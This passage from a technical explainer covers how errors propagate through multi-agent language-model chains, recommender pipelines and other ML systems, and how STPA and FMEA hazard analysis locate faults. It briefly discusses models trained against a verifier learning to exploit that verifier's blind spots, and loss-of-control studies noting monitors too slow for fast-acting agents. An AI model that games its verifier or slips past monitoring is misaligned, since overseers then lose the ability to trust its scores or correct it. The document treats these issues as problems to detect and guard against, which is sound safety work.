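Errors that models make on their own can become rarer as answers pass along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split the answers into single claims and used reference facts and a language-model judge to give each claim a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less well-supported claims.

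The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three. The last scores were 0.84 and 0.64 times the first, respectively.

The order of the models probably explains part of this fall. The published averages for each model match those for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. Llama's answers might have scored lower in any position. In a separate test of all six orders, the final score was 0.26–0.27 with Llama last and 0.33–0.34 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first, so its score in last position was about 0.8 times its score in first.

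Agents also lowered the score by removing claims. Jamshidi and colleagues matched the claims in each answer with those in the next. Later agents corrected about 35% of them, weakened the error in 19%, left 21% unsupported, made 7% worse and removed 11%. In another 4% of cases, they distorted or removed a correct claim.

Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769, even though unsupported claims decreased. The shortfall from perfect accuracy therefore grew by about 10%. A team that tracked only unsupported claims could come to prefer agents that say less.

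### Predicting the system's response from each agent's response

A single factor for a whole chain does not show what each agent contributes. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure how each agent responds to a planted error and combine the responses to predict the effect on the final output. They call the method REPA. Take a team of two agents, a researcher who reads documents and a writer who works from the researcher's notes. The method has five steps:

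1. Run the team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error planted in the researcher's documents. Keep everything else the same.
2. Have a separate language model, the observer, compare the two runs. It scores how much each agent's input and output differ, from 0 (no difference) to 1.
3. Repeat this for many questions and use regression to estimate two kinds of coefficient for each agent. Assembly coefficients give the share of a change in the documents or in another agent's output that shows up in this agent's input. The response coefficient gives the share of a change in the agent's input that reaches its output.
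4. For a new question, measure only the change where the error enters, and multiply it by the coefficients in the order in which the agents run.
5. Test the prediction against the measured change in the final output.

Suppose the planted error changes the researcher's input by 0.4, and the researcher's response coefficient is 0.9. The predicted change in the notes is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the writer's assembly coefficient for the notes is 0.8, the writer's input changes by 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288. If the writer's response coefficient is 0.5, the final text changes by 0.5 × 0.288 = 0.144, which is 36% of the change in the researcher's input.

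If both agents read the faulty documents, the error reaches the writer by two routes. With an assembly coefficient of 0.6 for the documents, the writer's input changes by 0.288 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.528. The final text then changes by 0.264, almost twice as much as before.

The full method tracks four kinds of error: false facts, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. Each coefficient becomes a four-by-four table, so a false fact in the input can predict an irrelevant passage in the output. The method handles loops by counting each run of an agent as a separate agent.

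Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows with three Qwen models, using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ranked the experimental conditions by how strongly the final output responded to the planted error. The correlation between REPA's predicted rankings and the measured rankings averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted error without accounting for the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

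REPA predicted the size of the change only slightly better than direct regression, with an average error of 0.23 on the 0–1 scale compared with 0.25. The method is therefore more useful for finding the most sensitive setup than for estimating how sensitive it is. In tests on ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

REPA also predicts only whether a team's output will change, and a change doesn't always make the output worse. For example, a team may swap one wrong answer for another. The observer's prompt described the planted error, with an instruction not to treat that description as evidence, so the scores may partly reflect what the researchers expected.

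### When later agents reduce errors

These results partly support a common objection to worries about error propagation, which is that later agents also correct mistakes. Whether they do so on balance depends on how many correct statements they spoil. Let *e* be the share of statements that are wrong when they reach an agent, *r* the share of wrong statements it repairs, and *d* the share of correct statements it damages. Then

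share wrong afterwards = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*d*

The agent's amplification factor is below 1 only if *er* is greater than (1 − *e*)*d*. Consider a reviewer that repairs 30% of wrong statements and damages 2% of correct ones:

| Wrong before review | Wrong after review | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 8.8% | 0.88 |
| 6.25% | 6.25% | 1 |
| 2% | 3.4% | 1.7 |

The reviewer moves the share of wrong statements in a draft toward 6.25%, so it improves drafts with more errors than that and harms drafts with fewer. A long chain of such reviewers would bring any draft to that level. The calculation is the same as for a retraining loop with a fresh error of 2% and a gain of 0.68.

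The formula fits the most robust result in Kim and colleagues' study, which is that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. They estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They attribute this to coordination overhead, but reviewers of good work also have fewer mistakes to fix and more correct statements to spoil.

To repair an error, an agent also needs some way to recognize it, such as the original source, another agent's answer or its own knowledge. The clearest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents that read the shared input received the same false information, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one did. For example, the accuracy of a mesh of agents using Qwen2.5-14B fell from 38% to 8% when they all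 received the error.

A different model may notice errors missed by the one that wrote the answer. In Jamshidi and colleagues' tests, the hallucination score fell from 0.418 to 0.371 when a model revised its own answer. When three different models worked in sequence, the final score was lower still, between 0.26 and 0.34 in all six possible orders.

Checking also takes effort that an agent might need for the task itself. Kim and colleagues report that agents in the Minecraft tasks used most of their budget keeping track of the inventory and had little left for useful communication. Better oversight also may not make up for weaker workers. On the web-research benchmark, strong workers under a weak coordinator solved 2 to 5 percentage points more tasks than weak workers under a strong coordinator in all three model families. With 100 tasks, each difference could be due to chance, but all three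 favor strong workers.

If a coordinator then picks the highest-scoring answer, the system as a whole may still amplify errors even when every earlier stage has a factor below 1. Suppose reviewers reduce the share of wrong answers from 10% to 8.8%, but the coordinator's scoring makes a given wrong answer twice as likely to be picked as a given right one. About 16% of the final answers are then wrong, so the whole system has an amplification factor of 1.6.

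## Measuring a whole pipeline and finding the part at fault

In the running example, the filter stops 90% of harmful items, and only 0.10% of the items that pass it are harmful. But of the items that score above 3 and appear in the feed, 1.7% are harmful, compared with 1% of all items posted. A team responsible for the filter could truthfully report either of the first two figures without revealing this increase.

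Even the third figure counts items, but exposure depends on views. If each harmful item in the feed got twice as many views as each benign one, 3.3% of views would go to harmful items.

### Prevalence and the violative view rate

YouTube publishes its own measure of prevalence, the share of views that goes to violating content, under the name "violative view rate". Each quarter, YouTube samples views, has reviewers decide which videos break its rules, and uses the results to estimate the share for the whole site. The rate excludes spam and livestreams.

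When YouTube (2021) began publishing the rate, it was 0.16–0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. The 2021 figure is too old to describe YouTube today, and the rules behind it have changed. A rule change can raise the rate even if people watch the same videos. For example, YouTube reports that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the rate in early 2025.

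Estimating a share as small as 0.17% with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points would require reviewers to label a simple random sample of about 650,000 views. Reviewers' mistakes add an error that a larger sample does not reduce. If reviewers caught every violation but wrongly marked one harmless view in 1,000, a true rate of 0.17% would appear as 0.27%. YouTube says it regularly evaluates its reviewers, but that its published confidence intervals don't account for their errors.

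Prevalence is still more informative than a count of removals. Google's *Transparency Center* reports that YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, but that count is weak evidence of how many people saw violating videos. According to YouTube, 64.7% of the videos that its automated systems were the first to flag, and that it removed in the last quarter of 2019, had no views. Removing more videos with no views would not change prevalence.

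An average can hide heavy exposure among a few users, as with the antisemitic feeds on Instagram. If everyone watches 600 videos a month, a rate of 0.17% could mean that each person sees about one violating video a month, or that 1% of users see about 100 each and the rest see none. To tell these cases apart, a platform would have to label many views from the same users, because a random sample of all views contains very few from any one person.

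Violating content may also be concentrated in a few channels. The Global Disinformation Index's *Monetising Hate* (2026) examined 100 English-language YouTube channels that it classifies as publishing hate speech. It estimates that they will generate $13.3 million in advertising revenue in 2026, of which YouTube will keep about $6 million. These figures are consistent with a low violative view rate, because 100 channels can generate millions of dollars from a tiny share of YouTube's views. Some of the revenue may also come from the channels' videos that contain no hate speech.

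Averaging over time hides short failures in the same way. Meta switched to publishing its integrity reports twice a year with *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If a fault raised views of harmful posts by 30% for four weeks, the quarterly average would rise by about 9%, but the half-year average would rise by less than 5%.

### Why component scores do not add up

Good components can combine badly, so testing each one separately, though easier, is no substitute for measuring the whole pipeline. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in the kind of system that YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest use. Several fast models, called nominators, each propose candidates from their own pool of items, and a slower, more accurate ranker chooses among them.

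They divide the value that the system loses on each recommendation into two parts:

total loss = (value of best item − value of best nominated item) + (value of best nominated item − value of chosen item)

The first part is the nominators' loss, which even a perfect ranker could not recover. The second is the ranker's loss.

One of their examples has three items, A, B and C. The first nominator can propose only A, and the second can propose B or C. The second nominator is a linear model that sees only two of the items' three features. On those two features, A looks like the exact opposite of C.

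| Item | True value | Second nominator's estimate after training on all items | Its estimate after training on B and C only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | −0.375 | not needed |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.00 |

Because A has some value and C looks like its opposite, training on all three items lowers the estimate for C. The second nominator therefore proposes B. The ranker correctly ranks B above A, and the user gets an item worth 0.50, less than the 0.58 average from picking one of the three at random. The ranker's loss is zero, so testing it on the candidates it receives would reveal no fault.

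Training the second nominator only on its own items solves the problem here, but the paper also gives a four-item example where that method fails and training on all the items succeeds. More data would not help in either case, because the nominator would still lack the feature. The researchers instead trained the nominators together and let the system learn which nominator should handle which items. On Amazon product data, this usually worked better than assigning items at random, though not with the smallest training set. They did not test it on a working platform.

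### Improvements that make the system worse

Improving one component can even make the whole system worse. Wu and colleagues (2021) call this a self-defeating improvement in *Fixes That Fail*.

In the running example, suppose engineers replace the filter with one that misses 80 harmful items instead of 100, but those 80 are more engaging, with an average score of 1.5 instead of 1. The miss rate falls from 10% to 8%, but the number of harmful items scoring above 3 rises from 2.3 to 5.3, and the harmful share of the feed rises from 1.7% to 3.9%.

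A better ranker can also prevent a nominator from learning. *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three items worth 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75. The first nominator can propose only the first item, and the second chooses between the other two. Each nominator favors items whose values are uncertain, so that it can learn them.

1. The second nominator proposes the item worth 0.25, because it knows little about it.
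2. The ranker already knows the items' values, so it recommends the item worth 0.50 instead.
3. No user sees the item worth 0.25, so the second nominator learns nothing about it.
4. The nominator remains uncertain and usually proposes the same item again.

The system mostly delivers 0.50 when it could deliver 0.75. A less trained ranker would sometimes have recommended the poor item, and the nominator would have learned from the feedback to stop proposing it. In simulations, the more training the ranker had before the nominators started learning, the more value the system lost.

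### Testing the output and the selected items

An end-to-end test runs the whole pipeline and checks a sample of its output. The violative view rate is such a test on a live service. It can show that something is wrong, but not which component is responsible.

*Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a report for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, makes the related point that prevalence describes what users see but does not by itself identify the cause. An A/B test can identify the cause by giving randomly chosen users a changed version of the system and comparing them with everyone else. If a platform lowers the weight on replies for one group and prevalence falls only in that group, the lower weight is the likely cause. The report warns that small companies may lack the data and staff to run such tests.

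Engineers can also test a filter on the items that the optimizer would select. They run the ranker on everything users posted, including the items the filter stopped, and label the items that score high enough to appear. In the version of the running example where the harmful posts the filter misses are more engaging, the filter would stop 73% of harmful items in this test, as calculated earlier, and 90% in a test on a random sample of harmful posts.

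Looking for misses among the items shown also takes fewer labels. In the original running example, one in 981 items that passed the filter is harmful, but one in 59 of those shown is. Finding ten misses therefore takes about 590 labels instead of almost 10,000. However, this sample leaves out misses lower in the ranking, and the next change to the ranker might move those to the top.

The same problem affects verifiers that judge whether a robot has completed a task. Wan, Yue and colleagues surveyed about 150 of them in *No Free Checker* (2026) and stress that an accuracy figure applies only to the kind of input used to measure it. One verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real video and model-generated video of the same tasks.

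### Checkers that training never used

Testing a verifier becomes harder once developers train a model against it, because the model may learn to produce the answers that the verifier misjudges. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the model with a panel of other verifiers that played no part in training. The scores before and after training give a ratio:

share of the gain that transfers = rise in the panel's score ÷ rise in the training verifier's score

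Suppose the training verifier's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and the panel's rises from 0.48 to 0.58. The ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, so a quarter of the gain appears in the panel's score. A negative ratio means that the panel's score fell while the training verifier's rose. Developers should report both score changes along with the ratio, which is unreliable when the training verifier's score has barely changed.

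The panel can also recheck the attempts that the training verifier accepted throughout training. If the panel rejects a growing share of them, the model is probably exploiting the verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did this for medical and science answers, but Wan and colleagues found no comparable measurement for robots.

The panel is useful only if its errors differ from the training verifier's. If both have the same blind spot, a false gain will also raise the panel's score. Language-model judges make correlated errors, which suggests that this could be common. The panel's scores also need to be kept out of model selection. If developers run training 20 times and keep the version that the panel scores highest, the panel has become part of the optimizer, and its score for that version will tend to be too high.

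Training can also invalidate a verifier's margin of error. Developers often calculate this margin from cases with known outcomes, and it holds for later cases only if they resemble the earlier ones. A model trained against the verifier may produce very different cases.

### Perfect replacements and injected errors

To find out how much a component contributes to a problem, engineers can replace it with a perfect version and measure the output again. For a harm filter, the replacement could be careful human review of every item in a small test. The improvement is the most that fixing this component alone could achieve.

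Hron and colleagues' theoretical analysis divides a recommender's loss between the nominators, which propose items, and the ranker, which chooses among them. The nominators' share is the loss that would remain with a perfect ranker. In their 2021 experiments on Amazon data, most of the loss came from the nominators when there were few of them, and from the ranker when there were many. About 10% of the items were correct choices, so ten nominators each proposing a different item at random would include at least one correct item about 65% of the time. Which component looks worst can therefore depend on how many nominators the system has.

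Replacing a component with a perfect one can also make the output worse. As Sculley and colleagues warned, a downstream model may have learned to compensate for the old component's errors. Engineers then have to retrain the downstream model before they can judge how much the replacement helps.

The opposite method is to inject a known error and follow its effects, as Yu and colleagues did with teams of language-model agents. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, used it on a simulated self-driving car. One module detects objects in camera images, another detects them in laser scans, and a third combines the results to locate the objects.

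The researchers' software intercepts data passing between modules, corrupts some of it, and sends it on. They simulated snow, rain and fog by setting each detection module's chance of error. In fog, the chance was 60% for both the camera and laser modules, while in snow it was 40% for the camera module and 25% for the laser module. In some runs the errors could occur throughout, and in others only during two 50-second periods.

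They distinguish primary errors, which a module makes on its own, from propagated errors, which faulty input triggers. A log of errors doesn't record which is which, so they estimate it from the timing:

rate of location errors = base rate + sum over earlier detection errors of *α* × *β* × e^(−*β* × time since that error)

The base rate covers primary errors. Each detection error temporarily raises the rate, triggering *α* location errors on average, and *β* sets how quickly this effect fades.

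In one numerical test, the base rate was 0.5 errors per unit of time, and *α* and *β* were both 0.3. Suppose a location error occurs one unit of time after a single detection error. The detection error adds about 0.067 to the rate, so the chance that the location error was propagated from it is 0.067 ÷ 0.567, or 12%. If ten detection errors had occurred at that earlier moment instead of one, the chance that the location error was propagated from any of them would be 57%.

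Pan and colleagues fitted the model to the first 180 seconds of each driving simulation and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. Its predictions were the most accurate in all seven weather scenarios. Its advantage was small when errors could occur throughout and large when they were intermittent. The test did not measure whether the model correctly identifies which errors are propagated.

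The result can also depend on how analysts divide the data. To save computing time, the researchers split the record into shorter windows and ignored propagation between them. The estimates stayed accurate with moderately long windows, but with very short ones the estimated *α* fell to 0.25 and the estimated base rate rose to 0.53. As a result, upstream errors were attributed to the location module.

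### How SETA compares traces

Another approach is to run a pipeline twice, on an original input and a slightly altered one, and find where the two runs diverge. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) turns this into an algorithm that gives each component a share of the blame. The algorithm doesn't need correct answers, only rules about what should stay the same. For example, adding light fog to a photograph of a railway signal should not change the signal's label.

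1. Run the system on the original input and record which modules ran and what each produced.
2. Alter the input, run the system again and make the same record.
3. Check each module's two outputs against its rules. A module passes only if it satisfies all of them.
4. Count the run as a failure if any module fails its check.
5. In each failed run, give a module one point if it broke a rule, and another if it ran in only one of the two runs.
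6. Divide each module's points by the total to get its share of the blame.

Suppose an object detector breaks its rules in 80 of 100 failed runs. A classifier that reads speed signs breaks its rule in 30 and runs only once in 10. The detector gets 80 points and the classifier gets 40 (30 + 10), so their shares of the total are 67% and 33%.

The 10 extra points illustrate a weakness in the algorithm, which attributes the fault to the classifier when the classifier ran in only one of the two runs. The classifier runs only when the detector finds a speed sign, so the detector's output must have changed between those runs.

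The choice of rules matters even more. Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on a railway inspection system with one detector and five classifiers. One of their rules requires the objects detected in the altered image to be a subset of those detected in the original. This catches objects the detector invents but not those it misses. A detector that found nothing in fog would pass all the rules they list, although missing an obstacle is probably the most dangerous mistake it could make.

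The detector had the highest blame score for every kind of image damage reported. In fog it scored 0.45, while the two classifiers that ran scored 0.30 and 0.10. These scores add up to 0.85, but the algorithm's shares should add up to 1, so it is unclear exactly what they measure.

Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on three image classifiers of known accuracy. Its estimates were all within two percentage points of the true values. It picked the wrong model as the least accurate, but the two least accurate were only 0.16 points apart. The classifiers worked independently, so the test didn't show whether SETA can trace an error from one module to the next.

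A "failure" in SETA means only that some module's output changed too much between two runs. The final answer may still be right, or may be wrong in both runs. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the rules may be incomplete and that the records show which modules deviate together, not which one caused the problem.

### Labelling the stage at fault in a retrieval system

If correct answers are available, engineers can trace each wrong answer back to a stage of the pipeline. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. The system splits the documents into chunks, retrieves the chunks that seem relevant, reranks them, and passes the best to a language model that writes the answer.

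Their method works backward from the answer:

1. If the language model received enough of the relevant chunks, blame the answer-writing stage.
2. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped relevant chunks that the system had retrieved, blame reranking.
3. Otherwise, if the question's key concepts are missing from the relevant chunks, blame the way the system split the documents.
4. Otherwise, blame retrieval.

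The researchers also labelled 377 wrong answers by hand, choosing the earliest stage that had gone wrong. The automatic method matched their labels on 57.8% of these answers. Chance would have produced about 28% agreement, given how often each method chose each stage. The automatic method attributed too many errors to the language model, including 40 of the 161 that people attributed to retrieval.

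Even these imperfect labels led to useful repairs. Leung and colleagues split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the language model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534 out of 3,108 questions.

| Stage blamed | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting documents | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Writing the answer | 272 | 288 |

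Errors blamed on the first three stages fell by 314, but the total fell by only 298 because errors blamed on the language model rose by 16. Some questions probably had two problems, with the language model misreading the right passage once it received it. The number of errors blamed on a stage can therefore overstate how many would disappear if that stage were repaired. The experiment also made both changes at once and didn't compare them with repairs chosen without the labels, so it doesn't show how much the labels helped.

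### When the interaction is at fault

Sometimes the blame cannot be sensibly divided between components. The table shows what share of the feed is harmful in the running example under four combinations of filter and ranker. The neutral ranker picks items at random rather than by engagement.

| | Neutral ranker | Engagement ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 0% | 0% |
| Actual filter | 0.10% | 1.7% |

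Replacing the actual filter with a perfect one removes all 1.7 percentage points of harm, and replacing the engagement ranker with a neutral one removes 1.6. These reductions add up to 3.3 points, almost twice the total harm, because nearly all of the harm occurs only when the actual filter and the engagement ranker are used together.

A team could average the effects over the two possible orders of repair, which would assign 0.9 points to the filter and 0.8 to the ranker. These numbers add up to the total harm, but they don't help the team choose a repair, because either replacement alone would remove at least 94% of it. The choice depends on what each replacement would cost.

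Neither SETA nor the retrieval labels have a category for a fault in how two components work together. SETA's shares are designed to add up to 100%, and the retrieval method assigns every error to exactly one stage.

Engineers can look for such a fault by testing the same replacement component with different versions of the other components. If a better filter reduces harm by about the same amount with any plausible ranker, they can reasonably attribute the fault to the original filter. If the reduction depends heavily on the ranker, as it does here, the fault lies in the combination.

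Some failures do have a single cause. When Facebook's feed failed to demote flagged posts, the classifier had flagged them correctly, and fixing the broken penalty solved the problem. In the example of the nominator that could not learn, both components behaved reasonably. The ranker recommended the best item it received, and the nominator explored items it was uncertain about. In 2020, Hron and colleagues proposed changing the connection between them. Whenever the nominator was less certain than the ranker about an item it had proposed, it adopted the ranker's estimate. In simulations, this ended the deadlock, and a better-trained ranker then improved the system instead of harming it.

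## Hazard analysis of the system as a whole

Engineers can trace a fault to a component only after a failure, but they can use hazard analysis to look for dangerous states of a system before those states cause harm. Older methods focus on which parts could break. A newer one, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also covers accidents in which every part works as designed, as the filter and the ranker do in the running example.

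### Fault trees and failure-mode analysis

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backward through the failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins failures any one of which is enough, and an AND gate joins failures that must all occur. If the failures are independent, the analyst can multiply their probabilities at an AND gate.

In the running example, a harmful post reaches the top of a feed if the filter misses it and the ranker scores it above 3. The filter misses 10% of harmful posts, and about 0.14% of all the items that pass the filter score above 3. Multiplying these figures gives 0.014%, or an expected 0.14 posts out of the day's 1,000 harmful ones. The correct number is 2.3, because a missed harmful post has a 2.28% chance of scoring above 3. A fault tree gives the right answer if the analyst knows to use that percentage. But a high score for an engaging post doesn't look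 like a failure, so the analyst may leave it out of the tree.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the ways individual parts can fail and traces how those failures could lead to an accident. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. Analysts list each part's functions and the ways each function could fail. They rate every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. A missed harmful post with ratings of 7, 3 and 6 would get a priority of 126. The list would certainly include the filter's misses, but it might omit the ranker's promotion of them, because putting engaging posts first is the ranker's function.

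Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that these methods work only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, the parts don't form feedback loops, and analysts can study their interactions in pairs. Older electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions. A feed whose ranker learns from clicks on the items it ranked violates at least one of them.

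Some newer AI proposals also calculate a system's safety score from the scores of its parts. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, suggests a conservative rule that gives a group of voting models the robustness score of its weakest member. But a majority vote can do worse than its weakest member. Suppose three models each handle 60% of inputs correctly, and every error is shared by exactly two of them. Two of the three are then wrong on 60% of inputs, so the majority vote is right on only 40%.

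### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and Thomas give several examples of accidents in which no part broke. On some car ferries in Washington State, rental cars would not start on arrival. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferry's movement triggered the device.

The Mars Polar Lander had software that shut down its engines when sensors in the legs detected a landing. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the engines shut down 40 meters above the surface.

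STPA, which Leveson and Thomas developed, treats such accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organization, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a model of the process, which can be wrong. In Thomas (2024), the lander's computer issues an unsafe command because the false signal causes its model to wrongly place the spacecraft on the ground. Replacing the sensor with another of the same type would not have helped.

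*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a similar failure in Google's infrastructure. A program reduces the computing quota of any service that uses less than its allowance. In 2021 the usage figure it received for one critical service was far too low, so it calculated a new quota below what the service needed. Google delayed the reduction for several weeks so that staff could intervene, but the system sent no notification. When the reduction took effect, it caused a major outage.

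The program had acted as designed on bad feedback. Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that the system had been in a hazardous state for weeks before the outage, which was plenty of time to prevent it.

### A worked analysis of a feed

STPA has four steps. The example here applies them to a feed like the one in the running example.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people affected consider unacceptable. Suppose the platform wants to keep viewers from being harmed by what they see and users from losing access to legitimate posts. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. The hazard for the first loss is that a harmful post can spread widely, and for the second, that a benign post cannot reach its audience.

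**Control structure.** The controlled process is the distribution of posts. The filter controls it by blocking posts, and the ranker by setting how many people see each one. A safety team sets the filter's threshold, and a ranking team sets the ranker's weights. The ranker receives clicks as feedback, while the safety team receives user reports and reviewers' labels. The generator is the users who post, whom the platform does not command, but they see how many views their posts get and may adapt.

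Drawing this structure already exposes a gap. The safety team receives no information about which of the filter's misses the ranker promotes.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss list four ways a control action can be unsafe. The analyst checks every action in the structure against all four.

| Problem | Example in the feed |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The filter does not stop a harmful post |
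| The action is wrong | The safety team loosens a threshold that is already too lenient |
| The timing or order is wrong | The ranker spreads a post before the filter returns a verdict |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | A limit on a suspect post's reach expires while the post is still waiting for review |

The analyst then works out causal scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the ranker might spread a video before the filter has finished checking it. Suppose the filter needs 40 minutes to check a long video whose total views start at 50 and double every five minutes. By the time the filter flags the video, it has 12,800 views. If the check took 20 minutes, the video would have only 800.

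Both components can meet their specifications here. The filter's specification might require it to catch 90% of harmful videos within an hour, and the ranker's might require it to order the available posts by predicted engagement in under a second. Neither specification covers a post that the filter hasn't judged yet, so the ranker treats it like one that passed. A test of the filter would count this video as a success because the filter caught it.

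This scenario implies a safety requirement that the ranker must not show a post to more than, say, 200 people until the filter has checked it. The video would reach that limit after ten minutes and stay there until the check finished, however long that took.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss sort causal scenarios into four types according to where the control loop goes wrong. The early-spreading video is an example of missing feedback. The table gives one more scenario of each type.

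| Where the loop goes wrong | Scenario | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's decision | The ranker treats all posts that passed the filter as equally safe and promotes the most engaging misses | Harmful items must stay below 1% of those shown, and the ranking team must test this before changing the weights |
| The feedback | The safety team counts only the misses that users report, sees a miss rate of 2.2% instead of 10%, and loosens the threshold | The team must estimate the miss rate from a sample that includes posts the filter passed |
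| The delivery of the action | The filter flags a post, but the ranker never applies the penalty, as happened at Facebook | The system must alert staff if a flagged post's reach does not fall |
| The process's response | The platform removes a post, but copies of it keep spreading | Removing a post must also remove its copies |

With the cut-off at 3, the running example would fail the 1% requirement, since 1.7% of the items shown are harmful.

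The analyst must also consider the second loss. If the filter crashes, the limit of 200 viewers would apply to every new post, including an urgent flood warning. The system therefore needs another requirement, such as having a person review unchecked posts from emergency services within five minutes. The analyst can use STPA to find conflicts between requirements, but the platform still has to decide how to weigh the losses.

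### What the methods have found in AI systems

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to an image generator with one filter for users' prompts and another for the finished images. They analyzed the preparation of training data, how the models fit together, and a filmmaker's use of the product. In the analysis of how the models fit together, FMEA produced 14 possible failures and STPA produced 16 unsafe actions. Across all three analyses, each method produced 47 results in total.

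The counts therefore favor neither method, but the methods found different kinds of problems. Both identified badly set filters. STPA also found problems between teams, such as safety requirements that arrive too late for the product team to use. It traced one possible error in the generator's settings to a missing feedback path, which testing either component alone would not have revealed. The product team tuned the generator without seeing the image filter's results.

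*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to image generators again and to two medical systems. One of the medical systems is a model being developed in the Netherlands to warn clinicians of sepsis in premature babies. An audit of such a model could find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still be harmed if a clinician trusted a wrong alert or misunderstood a correct one. The analysis also showed that the model's role depends on hospital policy. The alert is feedback if clinicians may ignore it, but the model is effectively a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it.

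Two more recent studies examined AI agents that work inside the companies that build them. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, started from a published outline of a safety argument and found human and organizational causes that the outline had not made explicit. For example, the staff responsible for shutting a system down might lack the authority to do so when managers want the work finished. Mylius acknowledges that the outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison does not show how much a thorough review by other means would have missed.

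Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, combined STPA with two related methods and applied them to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For instance, the documents named someone with the power to expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody with the power to restrict it. The paper also identifies the timing problem from the feed example, since a monitor that takes 30 minutes to respond may be too slow for an agent that acts in seconds. Some of the gaps may exist only in the documents, because companies do not publish all their procedures.

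All four studies found plausible hazards, but none tested whether its list predicted later accidents.

The reported costs vary widely:

- **Image generator:** 10 to 12 hours for each analysis, apart from the interviews and workshops that the researchers held to learn how artists and developers worked.
- **Google's pilot:** two engineers working part-time for five months, according to Mylius. The pilot's report says that finding the same defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.
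- **Google's later analyses:** weeks of engineers' time for each, which together turned up hundreds of scenarios, according to Falzone and Treynor Sloss.

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has found more than older methods in every comparison, at much lower cost. They developed the method, and Thomas also co-wrote the report on Google's pilot, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

### No probabilities, and different analysts

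Critics object that STPA lists scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. A team with 200 scenarios and time to fix 20 needs some way to choose. Mylius replies that probabilities are unreliable when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe, and that teams can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to. Carlucci and colleagues add that there are no past cases of catastrophic loss of control over AI from which to estimate a probability.

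That reply is weaker for a feed, where harmful posts appear every day. But a platform with so much data can measure the probabilities itself. Once the analysis has identified the early-spreading post as a hazard, engineers can log how many views flagged posts received before their verdicts, which they probably would not have thought to measure without the scenario.

The results also depend on the analyst, who decides what counts as a loss and where the system ends. Carlucci and colleagues accept that another team would probably produce a different list from the same documents. They argue that the method makes these judgments visible, so others can challenge them. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a fixed format for scenarios that helps reviewers spot gaps. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend having several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists.

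Comparing lists can also give a rough estimate of how many scenarios everyone missed. Suppose one analyst finds 20 scenarios and another independently finds 25, with 10 in common. The second analyst found half of the first one's scenarios, so the second list probably contains about half of all the scenarios. That suggests a total of about 50, of which the two analysts have found 35. If both analysts tend to miss the same scenarios, as filters often do, the true total is higher than 50.

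### A catalog of 150 incidents

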